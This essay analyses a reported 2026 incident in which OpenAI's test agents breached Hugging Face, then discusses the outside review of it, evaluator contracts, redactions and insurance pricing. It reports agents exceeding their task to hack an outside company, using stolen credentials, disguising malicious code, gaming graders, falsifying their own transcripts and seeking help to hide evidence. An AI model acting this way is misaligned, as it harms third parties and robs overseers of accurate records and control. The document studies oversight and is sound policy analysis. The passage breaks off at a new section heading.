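In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI let three outsiders write and publish a report on the attack, although companies' lawyers often discourage investigators from writing anything down after a breach.

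In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved. Their findings appeared on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. The outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

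### Three reviewers and seven questions

The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on contract for METR. They took no fee from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
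2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in METR's proposal for such investigations, published a day earlier. The agreement left out three of the proposal's topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

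OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read come from that week.

The reviewers could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could no longer use it either. Without the model, they could read what the agents had done but not test whether it would have behaved differently if, for example, every task had been solvable. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

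### How two days became six

The first visit ran from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. The reviewers started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more. By the end they had about 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. Most of the entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the reviewers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

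The reviewers then offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because the broader data would take too long to assemble, but it invited the reviewers back on 5 and 6 August to study what they had. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board during this visit. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the reviewers searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

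OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The reviewers already had some of these. They took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 99 to agents in the enlarged set. Because some transcripts have gaps, they estimate that the set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

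The fuller data changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they would have missed this if the review had ended on 6 August.

An underwriter could use the same check on a company's incident files. She would pick 100 entries at random from a record the company had not filtered, such as a list of all security alerts, and ask for the file on each. If the company could produce only 20, she would know it had shown her only a selection of its incidents. This partly solves the problem in Milgrom's model, where a buyer can't tell how much the seller has left out.

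### What OpenAI could remove or change

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such quotes, citing intellectual property, so the reviewers paraphrased other passages. OpenAI also removed some figures on the size of the tests and some details of how it trained and used the main model.

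The reviewers sent OpenAI six versions of their report between 1 and 21 August. OpenAI made redactions and commented on the drafts. In response to the comments, the reviewers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The reviewers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

This assurance is more credible than one from OpenAI would be, because the reviewers had seen the missing passages and had less reason to hide them. But it covers only information that mattered to their conclusions, which concern the seven agreed questions. An insurer would care a great deal about the exact number of agents in a test, which may not matter to someone asking whether the agents worked together. Reuters cites a person familiar with the labs' past dealings as saying that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property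 can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk.

The reviewers also admit to a conflict of their own. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They still stand by their substantive claims. They had taken no fee, but they felt pressure similar to that on an auditor who hopes to be rehired.

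Readers cannot tell which passages this concern affected. It probably affected the wording more than the counts, since a reviewer can soften a description without saying anything false. The reviewers still expressed alarm elsewhere. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot".

### AI agents as readers

The reviewers could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Even if the transcripts had averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, each would have taken 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the whole set would have taken more than 30 years of full-time work.

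The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, searching for particular kinds of behaviour and summarising what they found. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers could check only some of it by hand. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

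Another problem was that the reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers did not catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

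Some findings are therefore firmer than others. Anyone with access to the record could recount the messages, but the number of agents that considered warning a person depends on an AI system's reading of their reasoning. The system flagged ten possible cases, and the reviewers judged that between three and six were real. None of those agents warned anyone. A rare behaviour that the system failed to flag would not appear in the report.

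### What the review added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI's report covers more subjects, while the review examines the agents' behaviour more closely.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's review |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation among agents | How the message board developed and what agents used it for | About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
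| Motive | Agents were looking for answers to the test | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| Awareness | Agents reasoned openly about deceiving the automated graders | Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them |
| Damage to Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 data-server workers and downloaded four private code repositories | Outside the agreed questions |
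| Missed warnings | Signs of trouble from May onwards | Outside the agreed questions |
| Causes in training | Training sometimes rewarded cheating, which became more common | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI's own report contains the facts most embarrassing to its managers. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incidents understood the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on this account. OpenAI was willing to publish damaging facts, but the reviewers had no authority to check whether its list of missed warnings was complete.

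The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The reviewers had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 mainly sought information about the scoring, and about 30 mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. If the agents were mainly seeking answers, keeping answers off the internet would remove much of their reason to attack, but agents trying to fool the grader would still have a reason to attack any system that might reveal how the grader worked.

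The reports also seem to conflict on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But METR reports at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its result, all as small experiments. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different records from those the reviewers received. The reviewers could not settle this in their report because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. An insurer that plans to rely on a developer's logs after a claim should ask which records an agent could have altered.

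### Whether the review was open enough

OpenAI had hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, much as Capital One had placed Mandiant under its law firm. It could have stopped there and revealed much less, since no law appears to have forced it to go further. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the incident did not trigger a mandatory report.

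OpenAI instead gave the reviewers more than a thousand transcripts, which it said were unredacted, including the agents' raw reasoning. When the reviewers suspected that their data were incomplete, OpenAI ran a larger test, confirmed that data were missing, and then supplied most of them. It also raised the reviewers' rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, though it also wants developers to issue more such invitations.

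OpenAI benefited too. It used the reviewers' work in its own analysis, and its account became more credible because outsiders had examined part of the evidence. However, it also gave anyone who might take it to court a detailed public description of how its agents had behaved. The redactions protected some of its trade secrets but did little to reduce that legal risk.

Critics object to the limits on the review. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the breach, and note that it was limited to three researchers, six days and seven questions, and that OpenAI had the power to make redactions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called it "not exactly a complete study". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind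 of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US air crashes.

METR's own proposal is a better standard for judging the review than these general complaints. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's planned repairs would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The review established those facts within a month of the agreement. OpenAI has since agreed to further outside assessments of its models, but it has not announced that anyone will complete the root-cause investigation of this incident.

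The review showed substantial openness about what the agents did, but it provides almost no independent evidence about how well OpenAI managed the risk. For example, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The reviewers were not allowed to assess this claim, which would matter more than the agents' motives to an insurer deciding whether to cover OpenAI next year.

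### What an insurer could use to estimate frequency

The review counts about 700 agents in the attack but gives the total OpenAI launched only as "tens of thousands", so an insurer can only roughly estimate the share that took part. The share would be about 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.8% if it launched 90,000.

An insurer could not safely base a price on either percentage, because the agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. An insurer should therefore count the attack, which involved 700 agents, as one incident in however many similar tests OpenAI has run.

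OpenAI's report describes three other serious events. Agents gained unauthorised internet access in May, took control of the internal software store in June, and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. With the Hugging Face attack, that makes four in about eight weeks. The rate was 0.4% if OpenAI ran 1,000 comparable tests in that time, or 0.004% if it ran 100,000. The four events were also connected, since the agents on 19 July used material left behind by earlier agents.

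The reports are more useful for identifying what raises the risk. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. An underwriter could ask any developer how it finds and removes impossible tasks, and how long it lets agents keep trying.

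She could not apply the results directly to a bank or hospital using a released model, because OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards. OpenAI says the instructions it gives released products can make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely. That figure comes from its own preliminary experiments, and an insurer would want someone else to repeat them.

### What an insurer could use to estimate severity

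OpenAI measures the damage in machines, passwords and files rather than dollars. It reports no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. To estimate an insured loss from this, an underwriter would need to know what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs, whether it lost business, and what it or its users might claim from OpenAI. The underwriter would also need to know the cost of OpenAI's response, which included rebuilding systems and stopping work on the main model.

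Cyber policies often pay for investigations, and the $400,000 of free model use gives a rough idea of one part of that expense. It covered only the computing for six days' work by three people, not their time, the help from OpenAI staff or CrowdStrike's separate work. The figure is also OpenAI's price for using its own models, which may be well above what the computing cost OpenAI.

The worst plausible loss is even harder to estimate, because nobody has fully explained why the attack weakened when it did. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. The reviewers suspect that an outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. If a safeguard stopped the coordinators, an insurer could expect it to limit the next incident too, but if they stopped by chance,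 a similar attack could last longer and cost much more.

The agents' behaviour is only weak evidence of how much further they would have gone. One agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. The agreed questions did not cover whether agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, and the reviewers could not run the main model to find out. An insurer would need the results of such experiments to estimate the largest losses, and Hugging Face's repair and legal bills to estimate ordinary ones.

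## Contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators

During the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. Its usual contracts give it more control by requiring outside evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators more independence and spent the following weeks negotiating the details.

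### Approval before publication

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

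Some of METR's conclusions depended on information that only OpenAI could provide. Outsiders with access to the released model could check METR's finding that the model cheated on tests unusually often, but they could not have discovered the incidents that OpenAI described to METR. In those incidents, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Because OpenAI had detected them, METR was more confident that the company would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If METR had found the incidents alarming instead, OpenAI could have stopped it from saying so. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have done that, which makes METR's reassuring conclusion less persuasive.

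OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with evaluators. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet available to the public, the evaluator's work based on those outputs, and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model, so the findings would mostly be of historical interest. If the developer uses a model only internally, the evaluator may never be free to publish the model's outputs without consent.

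The contract excerpts let evaluators reuse their work only for non-commercial purposes such as research, so an evaluator could not sell its findings to an insurer without OpenAI's permission. The insurer would have to ask OpenAI for the report. A regulator with legal powers could get the findings more easily, because one excerpt allows disclosures required by law or court order, but the evaluator must first try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

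### From September's promises to November's agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer's premises or systems. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

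On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published their own minimum conditions. They wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They said frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. They also called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. There were more than 200 signatories by the time Reuters reported on the negotiations in October.

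Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October, one of the people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

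The sources were anonymous, but the replies support part of what they said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, even though Amodei had promised publication without editorial control. An initial approval period for new evaluators might help an inexperienced firm avoid accidentally leaking a secret. It also lets the company block an evaluator's first reports, when readers know least about the evaluator's judgement. OpenAI's position improved on its 2025 contracts if it gave up approval rights entirely and kept only the power to redact.

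On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that these assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

### What each evaluator may see and publish

The table compares the five arrangements. The entry for Faculty, a specialist AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture, comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The other entries rely mainly on announcements by OpenAI and Apollo, which thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes at length.

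| Evaluator and developer | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's", with no agreed standard for the details | Still undecided in September |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
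| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | No public results about internal-only models |
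| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

(Alignment assessments examine whether a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.)

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subversion. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or is intellectual property, but may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This limit helps only if Apollo learns that the information exists. OpenAI could also describe an embarrassing record as a security risk, and Apollo would have trouble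 checking whether it was one.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The results could show how often the model misbehaved during the training run, but an insurer could not assume the same rate for other models or for ordinary use by customers. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not settled its scope.

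Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. The follow-up would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models. This would be especially useful to an underwriter, because a good test reduces losses only if the company acts on the result.

OpenAI decides which employees the assessors may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that only two of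 the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

These terms give assessors much less access than an employee has, and OpenAI has not really disputed this. It replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list. But assessors have to know whom to ask for, and an engineer who saw managers dismiss a warning is unlikely to be on a list of people who can explain how the monitoring works.

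OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face review. thezvi says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing with an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that the promise should already have given them. The researchers' grievance against OpenAI is a reason to treat their account with some caution, but the published terms support their main complaint. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may also make current employees more careful about what they tell assessors.

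thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators can do this, and can also follow the decisions behind a model's release. That would be a much better deal for an insurer or regulator, but Anthropic was describing the role before it had settled the details. The comparison is between one company's intentions and another company's signed agreements.

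### Redactions and who judges them

Under redaction with notice, the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors miss 30% of attempts at subversion, and OpenAI redacts the figure. Apollo could still publish its conclusion that the monitors are unreliable and note that the evidence is confidential. An insurer would learn of the weakness but not its size. If the expected loss from undetected attempts is $300,000 a year at a 30% miss rate, it would be only $100,000 at 10%. The insurer would have to charge for the worse case or ask OpenAI for the miss rate.

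Contracts do not always provide for notice of redactions. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026, separately from the Hugging Face review. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An insurer reading the summary therefore could not know what to ask for. A developer applying for insurance under UK law would probably have to disclose important weaknesses from such a report anyway, since its senior managers would know about them.

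A different restriction applies to interviews, where Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an employee says that managers ignored two alerts, Apollo would need to find the alerts or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and an attestation gives readers a formal statement that they can later hold the company to. But OpenAI can also keep an awkward fact that Apollo cannot verify out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so an insurer at least knows to ask about the subject.

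The developer can also show the complete text to an outsider who judges the redactions on behalf of other readers. Anthropic has done this with METR, which reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage, meaning actions by an AI model that could contribute to a later catastrophe (METR, 2025). METR also received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6.

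The second review used four criteria for the redactions:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the reason Anthropic gave?
3. Did the redaction strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Did the missing passage matter to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

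Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside.

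This arrangement helps readers because a reviewer who can see the redacted text can check that the company's reason for withholding it is genuine. An insurer could ask the reviewer to apply an additional criterion, such as whether the redacted passages would change the premium.

However, METR judged only the passages that Anthropic had written and then removed, not whether Anthropic should have included other information. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the private answers persuaded METR to downgrade its criticisms. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR published the 4% figure and was largely reassured by the check, but readers cannot examine the check themselves.

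METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In METR (2026), a later review of another Anthropic risk report, it said that the report's evidence alone would probably have led it to reject one of the company's main conclusions, that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR accepted the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests. Publishing only METR's acceptance would have hidden how weak it thought Anthropic's evidence was.

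### Leaving without explanation

In early 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and tried a contract that gave the companies no right to approve the final public report. The companies did approve the release of their non-public information. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

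METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the concessions METR made to participating companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies could ask for anonymity instead.

A company's unannounced exit from an evaluation recreates the problem in Dye's model, in which outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or no news. Suppose an evaluator invites six companies, two refuse, and one of the other four leaves after seeing a damaging draft. The report names three companies, and the public cannot tell which of the missing three left and which two never took part. A company with a bad record can therefore accept the invitation, learn what the evaluator finds, and leave without looking worse than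 a company that declined.

The option to leave may still be worth offering in a first trial, because some companies would not take part without it. All four participants appear in METR's report, so none of them left. A contract for regular use could let companies leave but require the evaluator to publish the date they left, so that an insurer could ask why.

### Observers and work for rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed having their own employees observe evaluators at work, according to Reuters. OpenAI had already used a version of this during the test of its monitoring system. Staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the evaluators worked on OpenAI's computers, which never left the building.

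Requiring evaluators to work on company computers makes files harder to copy, but evaluators can still remember what they read. A company observer can keep an evaluator away from unrelated secrets and answer questions quickly. But the observer also learns which problems the evaluator is pursuing, perhaps before the evaluator has found the evidence. Employees are also less likely to criticise their managers when a colleague is listening. A better arrangement would let observers supervise access to source code but let evaluators interview staff in private.

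Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This addresses the risk that an evaluator will unintentionally use a training method learned at one developer to advise a rival. It also makes evaluators less able to compare companies. If two developers both say their monitors are standard for the industry, someone who has seen both can tell whether that is true.

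The effect of barring evaluators from working for competing developers depends on whether the bar applies to individuals or to whole organisations. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Accenture expects to work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture could comply with a bar on individuals by assigning separate teams, but a small nonprofit with three suitable experts might have to choose one developer. The bar would protect trade secrets, but it would make some evaluators less independent. If an evaluator that earns $1 million a year from each of four developers could serve only one, it would depend on that client for all its income and have much more to lose from a critical report.

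A cooling-off period extends the restriction after the work ends. If an evaluator finishes at one developer in March and may not join a rival until September, some of what they learned will be out of date by then. The period can also stop evaluators from taking a job with the company they have just assessed, which reduces the temptation to write a friendly report in the hope of an offer. Reuters mentions only a bar on simultaneous work. The main difficulty is that someone has to pay a specialist who cannot take other work for six months. Long periods would also discourage qualified people from becoming evaluators, and there are already few of them.

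### How much control a developer needs

Developers have a good reason to read a report before publication. An embedded evaluator may see source code, unreleased models and training data, and may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would save a rival months of work. The developer cannot recover a trade secret after publication. Secure review also makes companies more willing to share technical details. METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

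An evaluator's report can contain mistakes or give attackers instructions. The testing itself can also go wrong. OpenAI reports that Irregular, one of its security testing partners, misconfigured an environment that should have been sealed off, which let models reach the public internet. That incident is a reason for strict security during tests, but it doesn't justify giving developers control over an evaluator's opinions.

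Companies and their lawyers may also reasonably worry that an evaluator's criticism would become evidence in a lawsuit. In the same week that OpenAI announced its agreements, California sued it over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. But an insurer that may have to pay for such a lawsuit has just as much reason to want to see the criticism before it sells a policy.

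The evaluators' best argument is that embedding them with a developer adds little if the developer can block conclusions based on inside information, since anyone can already publish conclusions based on public information. A developer that pays for an evaluation and controls its publication can also publish the praise and suppress the criticism. Readers who know this should give the published report less weight, so even a developer with excellent safeguards loses some of the credibility it hoped to gain.

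Evaluators may also soften their findings to avoid a dispute. METR says that in its assessment of the four companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also pushed back on relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies had no right to approve the report, so METR's caution came from its need to keep good relationships with them. A stronger contract would not remove this pressure, but it would take away the developer's easiest way to exploit it.

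Developers need to be able to withhold specific facts, and a right to redact the report lets them do that. A right to approve the whole report mainly adds the power to suppress conclusions that contain no secrets. Some cases are harder, such as when a conclusion would reveal to attackers which kind of command a monitor cannot detect. Delaying publication for a fixed period while the developer repairs the monitor would usually be enough.

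Developers and evaluators will still disagree about some passages. An investor writing in The Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when publication might enable harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any important disagreement. He would also let the developer challenge factual errors, but not suppress findings or exercise other editorial control. The proposal is sensible, but the reviewer would need access to the same confidential information, and a developer that chose and paid the reviewer would recreate the original conflict of interest.

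### Who pays and who chooses

Access determines what an evaluator can find, but an evaluator that isn't independent may want to please the developer and leave findings out of its report. In the Accenture agreement, for example, Anthropic has promised Faculty broad access but already has a large business relationship with Faculty's owner.

In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to sell services based on Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). The companies would develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments, and about 30,000 of the roughly 799,000 people Accenture says it employs would receive training on Claude. Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, even though a damaging report about Claude could make Accenture's services harder to sell.

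The researchers' open letter, published on the same day as that choice, opposed evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture appears to have such business, though it depends less on the evaluation work than a small organisation would. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, which is less than 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. This is only partly reassuring, because the joint business in Claude gives Accenture another reason to protect the relationship. Giving Faculty's evaluators separate management and pay unrelated to sales of Claude would help protect their independence.

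Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that until then it will try different arrangements with different evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

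That rule prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The fee for the current report is the same either way, but a harsh report would reduce the evaluator's expected revenue next year by $600,000.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic was discussing an arrangement in which METR would use its own funds. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face review. None of this shows that METR changed a finding, but an insurer should ask about personal and professional ties as well as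 fees.

The other assessors have commercial interests too. In 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It also offers Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents, according to its *About Apollo*. Apollo might sell more of these tools if people worried about agents, or if developers saw it as a friendly partner, so it is hard to predict which way any bias would run. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the team evaluating it. This works for an employee who owns shares in OpenAI, but it can't remove Apollo's own commercial interest.

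Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Goodfire's debugging could make OpenAI's models safer even if it never published any criticism, but an underwriter should not count it as an outside check.

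Developers also choose their evaluators, and this would remain a problem even if someone else paid. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even if a public fund covered all of METR's costs, METR would still need OpenAI to grant it access. A fund that also assigned evaluators to developers would remove more of this pressure, provided that developers had agreed in advance to accept whichever evaluators it assigned.

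## How much access an auditor needs, and how to give it safely

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements gave its evaluators very different kinds of access. Goyal and colleagues, who criticised the limits on the Hugging Face review, ran experiments that month to measure what deeper access adds to an audit. They also tested whether more queries or computing power, which a developer may find easier to give, could make up for shallower access.

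### How the experiments worked

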